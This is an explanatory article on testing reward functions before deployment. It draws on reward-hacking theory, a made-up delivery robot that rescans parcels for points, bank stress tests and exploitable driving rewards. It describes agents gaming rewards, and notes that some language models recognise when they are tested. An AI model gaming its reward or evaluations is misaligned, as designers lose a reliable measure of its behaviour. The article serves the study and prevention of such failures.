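# Testing reward functions against historical and adversarial scenarios before deployment

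## What a reward function is and what can be tested before launch

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a game, a simulated road, or a conversation with a user. A reward function scores what the agent does, and training changes the agent so that it scores higher. If the function rewards something slightly different from what the designers intended, the agent learns that instead, and the consequences can be large. Testing a reward function before deployment means looking for such differences while they are still easy to fix, either before full-scale training or before the trained agent reaches the public. How much a passed test should reassure the designers depends on which faults it could have detected.

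### From a goal to a number

At each step the agent is in a state $s$, takes an action $a$ and arrives in a new state $s'$. The agent's learned rule for choosing actions is its policy, $\pi$, which may fix one action for each state or give probabilities over several. A trajectory, $\tau$, is one complete run: the situations and actions in order. The reward function $R(s,a,s')$ attaches a number to every step, and the return of a trajectory is the sum of those numbers:

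$$G(\tau)=\sum_{t} R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

Many papers also shrink later rewards by a discount factor, so ten points now count for more than ten points in an hour. Training increases the policy's expected return, $J(\pi)$, which is the average return over the trajectories it produces.

A reward function therefore ranks all possible trajectories from highest return to lowest, even if nobody has looked at the ranking. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) base a test on this ranking in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, and most other tests can usefully be thought of in the same way. The designers have their own ranking, based on the intended objective, but they have rarely written it down. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) attribute part of the difficulty of reward design to users who understand their own objective only implicitly.

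Researchers sometimes study the mismatch in toy worlds where they know the true objective. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) gives each of its small grid puzzles a reward function that the agent observes and a performance function that it does not. In one puzzle, the agent earns 50 for reaching a goal and loses 1 per step. The hidden function also subtracts 5 if the agent leaves a box against a wall and 10 if it leaves the box in a corner. The shorter path to the goal pushes the box to a place where the agent cannot move it back, and the visible reward does not discourage this.

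A proxy reward is a reward function that stands in for the intended objective and may differ from it. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* explains that the reward matching a task exactly is often sparse, giving 1 for success and 0 otherwise. Agents struggle to learn from such a rare signal, so designers often substitute a denser reward that also gives credit for partial progress.

Some proxies are a few lines of arithmetic. Others are graders, which many papers call verifiers. These are programs or models that check finished work and issue the reward. Others are reward models, which a learning algorithm fits to human or machine judgements about which behaviour is better. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies a grader that marks each answer against a list of criteria, and compares its marks with the unanimous verdicts of three frontier models from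 different families. The paper does not present the panel's verdicts as ground truth. The panel's members agree with human graders in medicine and science about as well as human graders agree with each other, scoring 79.4 to 81.3 on macro-F1, a measure of agreement.

### When a reward is hackable

Reward hacking is earning high reward in a way that fails the intended objective, and an exploit is one particular behaviour that does so. A well-known case is a boat in a racing game that circled to collect power-ups and ignored the track. (Human institutions have the same trouble with targets, under the name of Goodhart's law.)

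Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Two reward functions, $R_1$ and $R_2$, are hackable relative to a set of policies if the set contains two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

If $R_1$ is the proxy and $R_2$ is the true reward, which states exactly what the designers want, then moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable, meaning that raising it can never lower the true reward.

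The paper's example is a robot that can clean any combination of attic, bedroom and kitchen for an owner who values each room at 1. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is incomplete but unhackable, because switching from one selection of rooms to another never raises the proxy score while lowering the value to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, which the owner values more. Wrong weights can also make a proxy hackable. If the true values of the attic, bedroom and kitchen are 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 per room is unhackable. If the kitchen's true value is 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it scores the attic and bedroom together (worth 2.5) above the kitchen alone (worth 3).

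These safe cases exist because the robot has only eight policies to choose from. Skalse and colleagues prove that once the set includes every policy that can act at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. The argument is easiest for policies that may toss a weighted coin at the start of a run. Suppose two non-constant rewards are unhackable, and take one policy that is best under both and another that is worst under both. Blend them by playing the best with probability $\lambda$ and the worst otherwise. As $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 1, both expected returns rise steadily from their lowest values to their highest, so any other policy ties with the blend at $\lambda = \alpha$ on the proxy and the blend at $\lambda = \beta$ on the true reward, for some $\alpha$ and $\beta$. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ,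 the blend halfway between them beats that policy on one reward and loses to it on the other, so the pair is hackable. Therefore $\alpha$ equals $\beta$ for every policy, and the two rewards rank all policies alike. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal on the proxy does not help, since the theorem covers those as well.

For finite sets of policies, by contrast, some proxy is always unhackable without being equivalent to the true reward. Because any test suite is finite, a proxy can be unhackable relative to all the behaviours in the suite but still hackable relative to the behaviours that training can reach.

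The paper acknowledges that its definition is strict, because it counts even behaviours that score low on the proxy and high on the true reward, which training will almost never produce. Its example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. The paper also warns that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking".

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, think the condition is too restrictive and instead start from a base policy that represents ordinary behaviour, such as typical human driving. A reward function qualifies as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. The proxy is hackable if some policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy. This definition excludes rewards that were never sensible, and it counts a poor result as hacking only if the true reward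 falls below that of the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same definition in its proofs.

One of their test cases is a gridworld in which a robot waters tomatoes. The proxy also rewards the robot for standing in a sprinkler, from which all the tomatoes appear watered. The base policy earned a median true reward of 5.86, while an agent trained on the proxy without restraint earned 2.35. This definition is probably the more useful one for designing tests, because it directs attention to the behaviour that optimisation produces, where the proxy's correlation with the true reward breaks down even though it holds over familiar behaviour.

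### The reward and the policy can fail separately

Testing a reward function means checking whether the right behaviour earns the most reward, which is different from checking whether a trained policy makes the agent behave well. People confuse the two because the easiest way to examine a reward function is to train an agent on it and watch what it does, but the two tests can give different results.

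A sound reward can still train a bad policy. In some of the gridworlds the visible reward and the hidden performance function are identical, so the reward is correct by construction. Leike and colleagues trained two standard learning algorithms there, A2C and Rainbow, and both had trouble reaching the maximum return. In the puzzles where the two functions differ, the same algorithms learned to optimise the visible reward quite well and did poorly on the hidden function. DeepMind (2020) makes the corresponding point about exploits in general: they come from a misspecified task and not from any flaw in the learning algorithm, which did its job. (Deciding which kind of fault lies behind a particular failure takes methods of its own.)

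The opposite error is more dangerous because it leads a team to approve a flawed reward, which can look sound when the agent in the test is too weak to exploit it. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) reports capability thresholds at which an agent's behaviour changes qualitatively and the true reward drops sharply. Skalse and colleagues describe a similar pattern during a single training run, in which proxy and true reward rise together for a while, then the true reward collapses as the proxy keeps climbing. A team that stops its test while both are still rising will conclude that the reward is fine.

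### Where test scenarios come from

A historical scenario comes from records of past events, such as delivery logs, accident reports or old chat transcripts. It is realistic, but it covers only what people or earlier systems did.

People invent hypothetical scenarios that are plausible and would matter if they happened, such as a blocked road or an epidemic that fills the hospitals. These scenarios can include events that are missing from the historical record, but only those that people can imagine.

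An adversarial scenario comes from searching for ways to make the system fail. The attacker, which may be a person, a program or another model, tries a situation or a behaviour, checks the outcome and adjusts the next attempt to produce a worse one. The search does not take likelihood into account, so some of the scenarios it finds will never happen.

Some test scenarios are not clearly historical or adversarial. DeepMind's *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* uses a model of the environment to synthesise the behaviours that would be most informative for a reward model, then asks a person to label them before any agent acts. These behaviours are not taken from logs or devised by a person, but they are chosen more to provide information than to expose failures.

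### Three ways to test a reward

The cheapest method is to score fixed trajectories. Take a set of runs, compute the return of each and see whether the order makes sense. No training is necessary. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (2024) uses a bare version, which accepts a reward as "order-preserving" if successful trajectories get higher returns than unsuccessful ones. Muslimani and colleagues measure the degree of agreement with a person's ranking. Count the pairs of trajectories that the person and the reward put in the same order, $P$, and the pairs they put in opposite orders, $Q$. Without ties, their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is

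$$\frac{P-Q}{P+Q},$$

which runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. In a study with 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners, access to the coefficient raised the rate at which they picked reward functions that trained good policies by 41 per cent. That is encouraging, though 11 people working on one small test problem is thin evidence.

The trajectories need not be real. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) has language models draft a short list of measurable features for a task. For pandemic rules, these might be the share of people in critical condition, the severity of the restrictions and hospital capacity. A program then creates imagined trajectories by drawing random totals for these features, and asks a person or a model to choose between two of them. One question might compare few critical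 cases under a long, strict lockdown with more cases under lighter rules. The answers determine how much weight each feature gets in the reward function.

To check the result, they rank 500 simulated trajectories by the learned reward and by the true one. The trajectories come from an agent at various stages of training on the true reward, so they represent competent and half-competent behaviour reasonably well but exploits poorly. An agent trained on the learned reward might reach situations that appear in none of them. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) shows more generally that a reward model can have low error on its data and still produce a policy far worse than the best available, mainly because optimisation changes which situations come up.

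Searching for bad trajectories that score well tests for exploits directly. The search needs a way to generate behaviour and a judge of that behaviour other than the reward under test, either a person or a second measure. One run that the reward ranks above honest work and people rank below it is enough to show that the reward is hackable in the sense of Skalse and colleagues. Failing to find such a run proves much less, because the search may have been too weak.

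Training a test agent in simulation, solely to see what behavior the reward produces, comes closest to real conditions. It shows what an agent actually learns rather than what it could conceivably learn. Muslimani and colleagues note that this takes a lot of computation, and that designers who keep adjusting a reward until one agent behaves as intended can end up with a reward that suits only that algorithm or environment configuration.

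### A worked example: the delivery robot

In an invented example, a company wants a robot to carry parcels to the right doors quickly. The robot can carry 20 parcels. Its reward function adds 10 for every drop-off scan and subtracts 0.5 for every minute of the shift. The scanner records the parcel's code and the time, but not the location. The company has logs of human couriers who worked two-hour shifts with the same scanner.

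| Two-hour shift | Scans | Parcels delivered | Return at 10 per scan | Return at 10 per parcel scanned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good courier, from the logs | 12 | 12 | 60 | 60 |
| Slow courier, from the logs | 8 | 8 | 20 | 20 |
| One parcel, rescanned every minute | 120 | 1 | 1,140 | −50 |
| All 20 parcels scanned at the depot | 20 | 0 | 140 | 140 |

The historical test compares the two logged shifts. Twelve deliveries in 120 minutes score 120 − 60 = 60, and eight score 80 − 60 = 20. The better shift scores higher, so the alignment coefficient is 1 and the reward passes. This test could have caught a cruder mistake, such as rewarding distance travelled, which might have given the highest score to a courier who kept getting lost.

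Testing the reward function against the logs could not have caught a fault in how it treats repeated scans, because no courier in the logs scanned a parcel twice. More logs of the same kind would not help. Every recorded scan matches a delivery, so the proxy and the true reward correlate perfectly over the recorded steps. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much true reward a policy gains as it raises a correlated proxy. With perfect correlation, the bound guarantees that any gain in proxy reward is also a gain in true reward. But it applies only to policies that stay within the states and actions the base policy sometimes visits, so it does not cover a policy that rescans parcels.

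A search over simulated shifts then finds one in which the robot drops one parcel and scans it every minute, scoring 1,200 − 60 = 1,140. When that shift is added to the two from the logs, the reward ranks only one of the three pairs the way a person does, and the coefficient falls from 1 to −1/3. The company changes the rule to reward only one scan per parcel. The rescanning shift now scores 10 − 60 = −50, the logged shifts keep their scores, and the coefficient returns to 1.

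The corrected reward can still be exploited, as the last row of the table shows. A robot that scans its whole load at the depot and never leaves earns 140, more than twice the return of the good courier. A search that stopped at its first success, or a retest of only the known exploit, would miss this. The search can also find only exploits that the simulator allows. If the simulator's programmer had assumed that a parcel disappears from the list after one scan, the search could not have produced the rescanning shift. The search also doesn't show whether a learning agent would find the same exploit.

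A test agent would help with that last point. Under the original rule, a second scan is one action away from the first, while the next genuine delivery is about ten minutes' drive away, so an agent that starts with random actions would probably begin rescanning early. An agent that starts by imitating the couriers, with a penalty for straying from their habits, might deliver parcels for the whole test and leave both faults undiscovered. Its good behaviour would be evidence about that agent and its training set-up, but the company would learn little about what a stronger agent, or the same one without the penalty, would do with the same reward.

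## Bank stress tests and scenario planning

Bank supervisors also test against hypothetical scenarios. To find out whether a bank could survive a severe recession, they estimate how much capital it would have left if one hit its current loans and investments. Capital is what the bank owns minus what it owes, and it absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. One of these tests failed badly after its designers had published every equation, and economists have since rerun it to find out why.

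### How a supervisory stress test works

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, tests the largest American banks every year. Each test begins with a scenario that sets paths for several economic variables. In the 2026 scenario (Federal Reserve, *2026 June Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test Introduction*, 2026), unemployment rises by 5.5 percentage points to 10 per cent, house prices fall by 30 per cent, and the interest rate on three-month government debt drops from 3.7 to 0.1 per cent.

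Statistical models then turn the scenario into losses for each bank. Suppose a model estimates that 6 per cent of a certain kind of mortgage will default if house prices fall that far, and that each default costs a third of the loan. A bank holding $100 million of these mortgages would lose $2 million. Other models estimate losses on credit cards and business loans, and the income that the bank would still earn. Leaving out taxes and dividends, the bank passes if

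$$\min_t \frac{C_0+\sum_{i\le t}(I_i-L_i)}{A_t}\;\ge\; m,$$

where $C_0$ is its starting capital, $I_i$ its income after expenses in quarter $i$, $L_i$ its losses in that quarter, $A_t$ its assets weighted by risk, and $m$ the required minimum. The bank must stay above the minimum in the worst quarter, so a recovery at the end does not help.

Under the 2026 stress test scenario, the 32 banks together would have lost nearly $708 billion, and their capital ratio would have fallen from 12.8 per cent to a low of 11.2 per cent, according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Finds Large Banks Can Manage "Severely Adverse Stress"*. All 32 stayed above their capital minimums, the Federal Reserve (2026) reported. The Federal Reserve's *2026 Final Supervisory Stress Test Scenarios* (2026) explains that the results normally also help to set how much capital each bank must hold. Banks therefore have money at stake in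 the design of the test.

### Past crises, invented recessions and reverse tests

A supervisor can copy a scenario from a past crisis, which shows that such events are possible but limits the scenario to the severity of that crisis. The Federal Reserve invents its recessions, so it can go beyond the historical record, but critics can then question whether the scenarios are plausible. FindKnowDo's *Banking Associations Urge Fed to Revise 2026 Stress Tests* reports that banking associations called the draft 2026 scenario overly severe and out of line with historical data.

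In a reverse stress test, analysts start from failure and work out what could cause it. The basic minimum capital ratio is 4.5 per cent, so the ratio for the 32 banks as a group would need to fall by 8.3 points to reach it, about five times the fall in the 2026 test. Analysts would then look for events that could cause such a fall. These might include a much deeper recession, or something the recession scenario leaves out, such as a run on deposits that forces banks to sell bonds at a loss. The method still relies on a model to estimate the losses from each event, and if the model underestimates them, failure will look less likely than it is.

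### The test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are government-sponsored companies that buy American home loans or guarantee them against default. In 1992 Congress created the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) to supervise them and told it to base a capital requirement on a stress test. OFHEO took almost a decade to finish the test, which came into force in 2002. In all 24 quarters that the test ran, both companies reported more capital than it required. In September 2008 the government judged them insolvent and took control, and the Treasury eventually gave them $187.5 billion.

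In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, Atlanta and Boston Federal Reserve Bank economists Frame, Gerardi and Willen rebuilt the part of the test that dealt with 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about three quarters of the companies' business.

By law, OFHEO had to base the scenario on the worst losses on loans made over at least two consecutive years in neighbouring states that together held at least 5 per cent of the US population. It chose loans made in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma in 1983 and 1984. The test assumed that house prices would follow the same path as in the West South Central region from 1984 to 1993. OFHEO ran the test twice, once with a sharp rise in interest rates and once with a sharp fall, and used the worse result to set the requirement.

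To estimate losses under the scenario, OFHEO used a statistical model of which borrowers would default and which would repay early. Its inputs included the age of the loan, the size of the loan relative to the value of the home, and the probability that the borrower now owed more than the home was worth. OFHEO fitted the model to loans made between 1979 and 1997. It never refitted the coefficients or added a variable, even though lending had changed. In data from before 2000, a loan for more than 90 per cent of a home's value was about four times as likely to default as a loan for less than 60 per cent. By the end of 2008 the ratio had reached 16.

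Frame and colleagues first tested the default model on its own, using the house prices and interest rates that actually occurred so that the scenario could not cause any error. At the end of 2007 the real two-year default rate was about 2 per cent, while the model predicted about 0.5 per cent. Refitting the model every quarter to the latest seven years of data roughly halved the error after 2006. They then ran the full ten-year stress test with the original model and two improved ones, and compared the losses with the 0.45 per cent capital requirement that the law set for loan guarantees regardless of the test.

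| Default model, with OFHEO's own scenario | When projected losses passed 0.45% of loan balances | Projected loss when the government took control |
|---|---|---|
| As published in 2001 | Third quarter of 2008 | 0.51% |
| Refitted every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 | 1.70% |
| Refitted, with extra variables | Near the end of 2007 | About 3.70% |

The extra variables were credit scores, missing income documents, local unemployment and county house prices. The last two did most of the work.

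The scenario was also too mild. House prices fell by 11 per cent from peak to trough in the test, but by almost 18 per cent in reality. The test also had prices rising by 2 per cent over the first ten quarters, although mortgages are most likely to default in their first few years. With the actual path of prices after 2006 and the best of the three models, projected losses reached 0.67 per cent in the third quarter of 2006, two years before the collapse. Frame and colleagues think it fair to criticise OFHEO for the early rise in prices, but not for failing to foresee an 18 per cent fall, because the costs of a scenario harsh enough to rule out any failure might exceed the benefits.

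A third weakness was that the test covered only loans the companies already held and assumed they would make no new ones. A better model and a harsher scenario would not have fixed this. More than half of the mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007. The rerun therefore implies that if the same crash had come two years earlier, the companies could have survived it with no capital, which the economists find implausible.

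Frame and colleagues conclude that an updated model would have given OFHEO a more timely warning. That seems right, but OFHEO could not have known in 2006 what path house prices would take. Refitting the model while keeping its own scenario would have produced the warning only three quarters earlier. Raising capital requirements at that point would also have restricted lending in a falling market, which Frame and colleagues acknowledge might have made the crisis worse.

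### Should banks see the test in advance?

The law required OFHEO, the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, to describe its stress test in enough detail for anyone with the data to run it. OFHEO published the scenarios, equations and coefficients, so the companies could work out how much a loan would change their capital requirement before they bought it.

*Supervisory Stress Tests, Model Risk, and Model Disclosure* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2013), an earlier draft of the study, said that publication had let the companies take risks that the model missed, such as loans to people with weak credit histories. The 2015 version says more cautiously that publication "would have allowed" this. The later wording fits the data better, because the credit score at the tenth percentile of loans fell only modestly, from 650 in 1999 to 625 in 2007, and the study does not measure how much of the companies'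 lending was a response to the test.

The evidence that publishing the test caused it to become outdated is stronger, though still circumstantial. Any material change had to go through public comment. Frame and colleagues add that the companies had powerful allies in Congress, which controlled OFHEO's budget, so its staff had a strong reason not to change the rule.

The Federal Reserve is now moving partway towards the same openness. It already published its scenarios and basic method, and has made such disclosures since the first test in 2009 (Federal Reserve, 2025). But it had been wary of releasing the full models because that might make the test a poorer guide to how banks would cope with a surprise, according to American Banker's *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models*. A lawsuit in 2024 changed this, according to Hintze (2026). In October 2025 the board proposed to publish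 the models' equations, variables, coefficients and limitations, and to let the public comment on future scenarios (Federal Reserve, 2025).

The ABA Banking Journal (2025) reported that Michelle Bowman, the board's vice chair for supervision, argued that the programme had suffered from limited transparency, unreasonable year-to-year swings and the lack of any real way to appeal. The American Bankers Association and the other plaintiffs in the lawsuit said anyone would now be able to review the models. Governor Michael Barr cast the only vote against. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) predicted that banks would game the test and that it would become "an ossified exercise" offering false comfort.

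In February 2026 the board decided to keep banks' existing capital buffers until 2027, when it could calculate new ones with models that had gone through public comment. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, called this the stagnation he had warned about. Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* that the board approved the final rules on 30 September 2026, again by six votes to one. According to TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*, the board will average each bank's last two results from 2028, and expects this to help halve the yearly swings in requirements. Averaging also delays the full effect of a worse result. If a bank's projected fall in capital rises from 2 points to 4, the average is only 3 in the first year.

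The Fannie Mae case supports Barr's argument about stagnation better than his argument about gaming. Even on stagnation the comparison is imperfect, because the Federal Reserve will seek comments every year and can keep revising its models, whereas OFHEO left its models unchanged for the life of the rule. The first round of comments also did not obviously soften the test. Despite the banks' objections, the Federal Reserve (2026) described the final 2026 scenarios as "substantially similar" to the drafts.

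Outside scrutiny has a mixed record too. Frame and colleagues could diagnose the OFHEO model because OFHEO had published it, but they did so after the collapse. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the test in 2002 and advised OFHEO to keep leaving out new loans, because any assumption about them would be speculative.

Barr has suggested a different solution, summarised in PwC's *Our Take* (2025). Supervisors would set standard capital buffers by regulation instead of calculating them from the test results. Banks would then have much less to gain from tailoring their business to the test, whether or not they could see it.

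### Testing a plan against many futures

The results of a stress test with one or two scenarios depend heavily on who chose the scenarios. Traditional scenario planning has the same weakness, because planners write a few contrasting stories about the future and ask how a plan would fare in each. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, developed robust decision making to reduce this dependence.

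They start with a plan, such as a city's programme for its water supply, and a simulation of how it would perform. They list what they are unsure about, perhaps rainfall, population and the price of imported water, and give each a wide range without trying to agree on probabilities. A computer draws hundreds or thousands of combinations from these ranges. Each combination is one future, and the computer runs the plan in all of them. The analysts may count a failure whenever the city runs short of water, or they may measure regret. If $V(p,f)$ is the value of plan $p$ in future $f$, then

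$$\text{regret}(p,f)=\max_q V(q,f)-V(p,f),$$

where $q$ ranges over all the plans on offer. A plan with low regret in nearly every future is robust, even if it is never the best.

An algorithm then looks for a simple description of the futures in which the plan fails, such as "rainfall down by more than a tenth and population up by more than a fifth". Analysts judge the description by its coverage, the share of all failures that it includes, and its density, the share of its included futures in which the plan fails. People don't need to discuss how likely those conditions are, or whether to change the plan, until after this step. The procedure resembles a reverse stress test, except that a computer has already tested the plan in the different futures.

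Adding scenarios does not correct a flawed simulation. If OFHEO had run thousands of house-price paths through its old default model, it would probably have produced thousands of default forecasts that were too low.

### From a bank's capital to a reward function

The invented delivery robot can show how much of this applies to reward functions. Its corrected rule still rewards a scan wherever it takes place. Suppose the company tests the rule on two-hour shifts, combining loads of 6, 12, 18 and 20 parcels with delivery times of 5, 10, 15 and 20 minutes per parcel, which gives 16 scenarios. In each scenario, the company compares a robot that delivers parcels as intended with one that scans them all at the depot and never leaves.

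The depot robot scores higher in eight of the 16 futures, whenever the load is too big to deliver in two hours. The description "at least 12 parcels and at least 10 minutes per delivery" fits nine futures, including all eight failures, so its coverage is 100 per cent and its density 89 per cent. Smaller loads would not solve the problem, because the two robots tie in the other eight futures, where both scan every parcel. The delivering robot never scores higher, so the company needs to change the reward rule.

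This analysis works only because somebody had already thought of scanning at the depot. If the company had compared only fast and slow couriers, the reward would never have ranked the slow one higher, however many futures it tested. Bank supervisors can learn a good deal by testing capital against events alone, because a recession is not directed at a bank's weak spots. Robust decision making also varies only the world around a plan. A reward test has to vary the agent's behaviour as well, because training tries different behaviours and reinforces the ones that score well.

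Banks adapt to their rules, which is why the dispute over disclosure matters. Economists call the broader problem the Lucas critique, meaning that a pattern measured under one policy may disappear when people respond to another. OFHEO's decision to ignore new loans is probably the closest parallel to a common mistake in testing rewards, which is to score only the trajectories the present agent produces and leave out the ones that training will add. Predicting those trajectories is speculative, as the auditors said of new loans, but designers can train a test agent and see which trajectories it produces, whereas OFHEO could not run Fannie Mae ten years ahead to see what it would buy.

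Secrecy helps reward designers less than it helps bank supervisors. Designers can keep their test scenarios out of training, although some language models can recognise when they are being tested. They cannot hide the reward function in the same way, because each score the agent receives during training carries some information about what the function rewards, even if the agent never sees the code.

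## Driving rewards scored on crash, idle and success

Designers can test a reward function for a self-driving car by adding up the reward it would give for a few imagined journeys. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) did this with reward functions that other researchers had published. They gathered 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, chose ten to study closely, and wrote to the researchers for details missing from the papers. They found serious faults in most of the reward functions using simple arithmetic, without training any agents.

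### Eight checks

Knox and colleagues turn the exercise into eight checks. A reward that fails any of the first four has a fault, while failing any of the last four is a warning to examine it more closely.

| Check | What the tester looks for | Example from driving |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Reward for a way of driving instead of its outcome | A penalty for every lane change |
| 2. Preference order | Two journeys that people and the reward rank differently | A crash that scores above staying parked |
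| 3. Risk tolerance | A crash rate that people would reject but at which driving still pays | One collision every kilometre |
| 4. Loopholes | A bad habit that earns extra reward | Circling to collect the same progress reward again |
| 5. Missing attributes | An outcome that matters but doesn't affect the score | Passenger comfort |
| 6. Redundant attributes | Two terms that charge for the same outcome | A collision penalty on top of repair costs |
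| 7. Trial-and-error design | Weights adjusted until one agent behaved well | All eight papers whose authors described their process |
| 8. Incomplete description | No full account of the reward, discount factor, time step or what ends a run | Nine of the ten papers studied closely |

Reward shaping adds reward for behaviour that usually helps, so that the agent gets feedback before it has learned to finish a trip. Knox and colleagues are confident that 13 of the 19 papers did this. Eight of the 13 were among the ten that they studied closely, and none of those eight separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether it could change which policy was best. Shaping can easily change the best policy. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. One paper, on a racing game, acknowledged that its cars did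 not take the best line because the reward encouraged them to stay in the middle of the track.

A fuel penalty can also discourage a useful manoeuvre, such as accelerating out of danger. Unlike shaping reward, though, it reflects something the owner pays for. An agent can collect shaping reward while making the total worse, but with the right weights, burning a little more fuel to avoid a collision improves the total.

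### Crashing halfway or staying parked

The preference check compares two imagined cars, one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and one that never leaves its parking space. Nearly everyone would prefer the parked car, so a sound reward should give it the higher return.

One of the ten papers introduced CARLA, an open driving simulator. As Knox and colleagues describe it, its reward function gives 1 for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of speed gained. It deducts 2 when the car is entirely in the wrong lane and 0.00002 for total collision damage, which equals the reward for 0.02 millimetres of progress. On a 1 km trip, a car that reaches 60 km/h, swerves entirely into the wrong lane and is wrecked halfway scores 500 + 3 − 2 − 0.00002, or about 501, while a parked car scores 0.

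Knox and colleagues could do this calculation for nine of the ten rewards; in the tenth paper's task, collisions seem to be impossible. They also calculated the return for a successful trip.

| Task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
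| Town driving, original CARLA reward | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Town driving, learned partly by imitation | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Town driving, with a separate motion planner | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| Town driving, with traffic lights | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Highway | 674 | 0 | 1,358 |
| Racing game | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |

Only the rewards for crowds and intersections put the parked car above the crash. The other seven pay more for crashing, though it is fair to excuse the racing game, where a crash hurts nobody. (The paper prints −515.71 for the crash in the crowd, but its formula and its later figures both imply about −2,342.)

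These returns depend on assumptions about speed, route length and how well the car drives before it crashes. Knox and colleagues list the assumptions and expect other reasonable choices to give the same overall result. They also left out discounting, although nearly all the papers discounted later rewards in training. Discounting would probably not make the failing rewards pass, because it shrinks a penalty at the end of a drive more than the rewards earned at the start.

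### Kilometres per collision

A reward can pass the preference check with a crash penalty that is still far too small. The risk check asks how often a car could crash before driving stopped being worthwhile. Suppose each trip succeeds with probability $p$ and otherwise ends in a crash halfway. At the indifference point, driving has the same expected return as staying parked:

$$G(\text{idle}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash}).$$

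At that point the car completes $p/(1-p)$ trips for every crash, plus half of the trip on which it crashes. If a full trip is $L$ kilometres long, the car drives

$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}+0.5\right)L$$

kilometres per collision. If it crashes less often than this, the reward favours driving.

In an invented example, a reward function gives 100 for completing a 10 km trip, −100 for a crash and 0 for staying parked. If $p$ is the probability of completing the trip, driving and staying parked score equally when $0 = 100p - 100(1-p)$, so $p = 0.5$. The car then completes one trip for each crash, which comes to 15 km per collision if crashes happen halfway through a trip on average. No designer who chose these rewards would have meant to approve of that crash rate.

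If the car earns its 100 points evenly along the route, it has 50 when it crashes, so the penalty behind the −100 must be 150. The car earns that much in 15 km at 10 points per kilometre. In general, if a reward pays evenly by distance and nothing for staying parked, the collision penalty must equal the reward per kilometre times the kilometres per collision that the designers require. At 10 points per kilometre, a standard of one collision per million kilometres would need a penalty of 10 million. The CARLA reward would need a penalty of about a billion by the same rule, but its actual penalty is about 2.

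For the two rewards that passed the preference check, the indifference points are 1.02 km per collision in the crowd and 0.11 km at the intersection. Knox and colleagues compared these with estimates of police-reported crash rates for American drivers. Their least safe benchmark was a drunk driver aged 16 or 17, whose rate they estimated by multiplying the crash rate for that age group by 37. The reward for driving in crowds was the strictest of the nine, and it still favoured a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager over a parked car. The seven rewards that failed the preference check have no indifference point, because even a car that crashes on every trip earns more than a parked one.

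The exact figures depend on the score for staying parked. In the crowd task, Knox and colleagues deducted a point a second from the parked car, up to a two-minute limit, which gives the −120 in the table. On the highway, where stopping would be dangerous, they assumed that the car could decline the trip for a score of 0. If the car in the crowd could also decline for 0, staying parked would beat even a perfect trip, which scores −31. The number of kilometres therefore means little until a tester has settled the score for not driving. For the intersection, the choice hardly matters, because declining for 0 raises the threshold only to about 0.26 km.

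Knox and colleagues suggest measuring everything in money, so designers don't have to invent weights. Some prices already exist. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million, based on what people will pay for small reductions in risk. Designers would still need to check the indifference point. If a trip brought a net benefit of $1 per kilometre and deaths were its only other cost, the reward function would favour driving over not driving as long as the car killed fewer than one person every 11.6 million kilometres. The public might want a much stricter standard.

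### Would a heavy penalty stop the car from driving?

A new agent drives badly. If the penalty for each collision is 10 million, the agent may correctly learn that its driving isn't good enough and stay parked. It then gets no practice and never improves. On this view, designers deliberately choose a lenient penalty to keep the agent driving while it learns.

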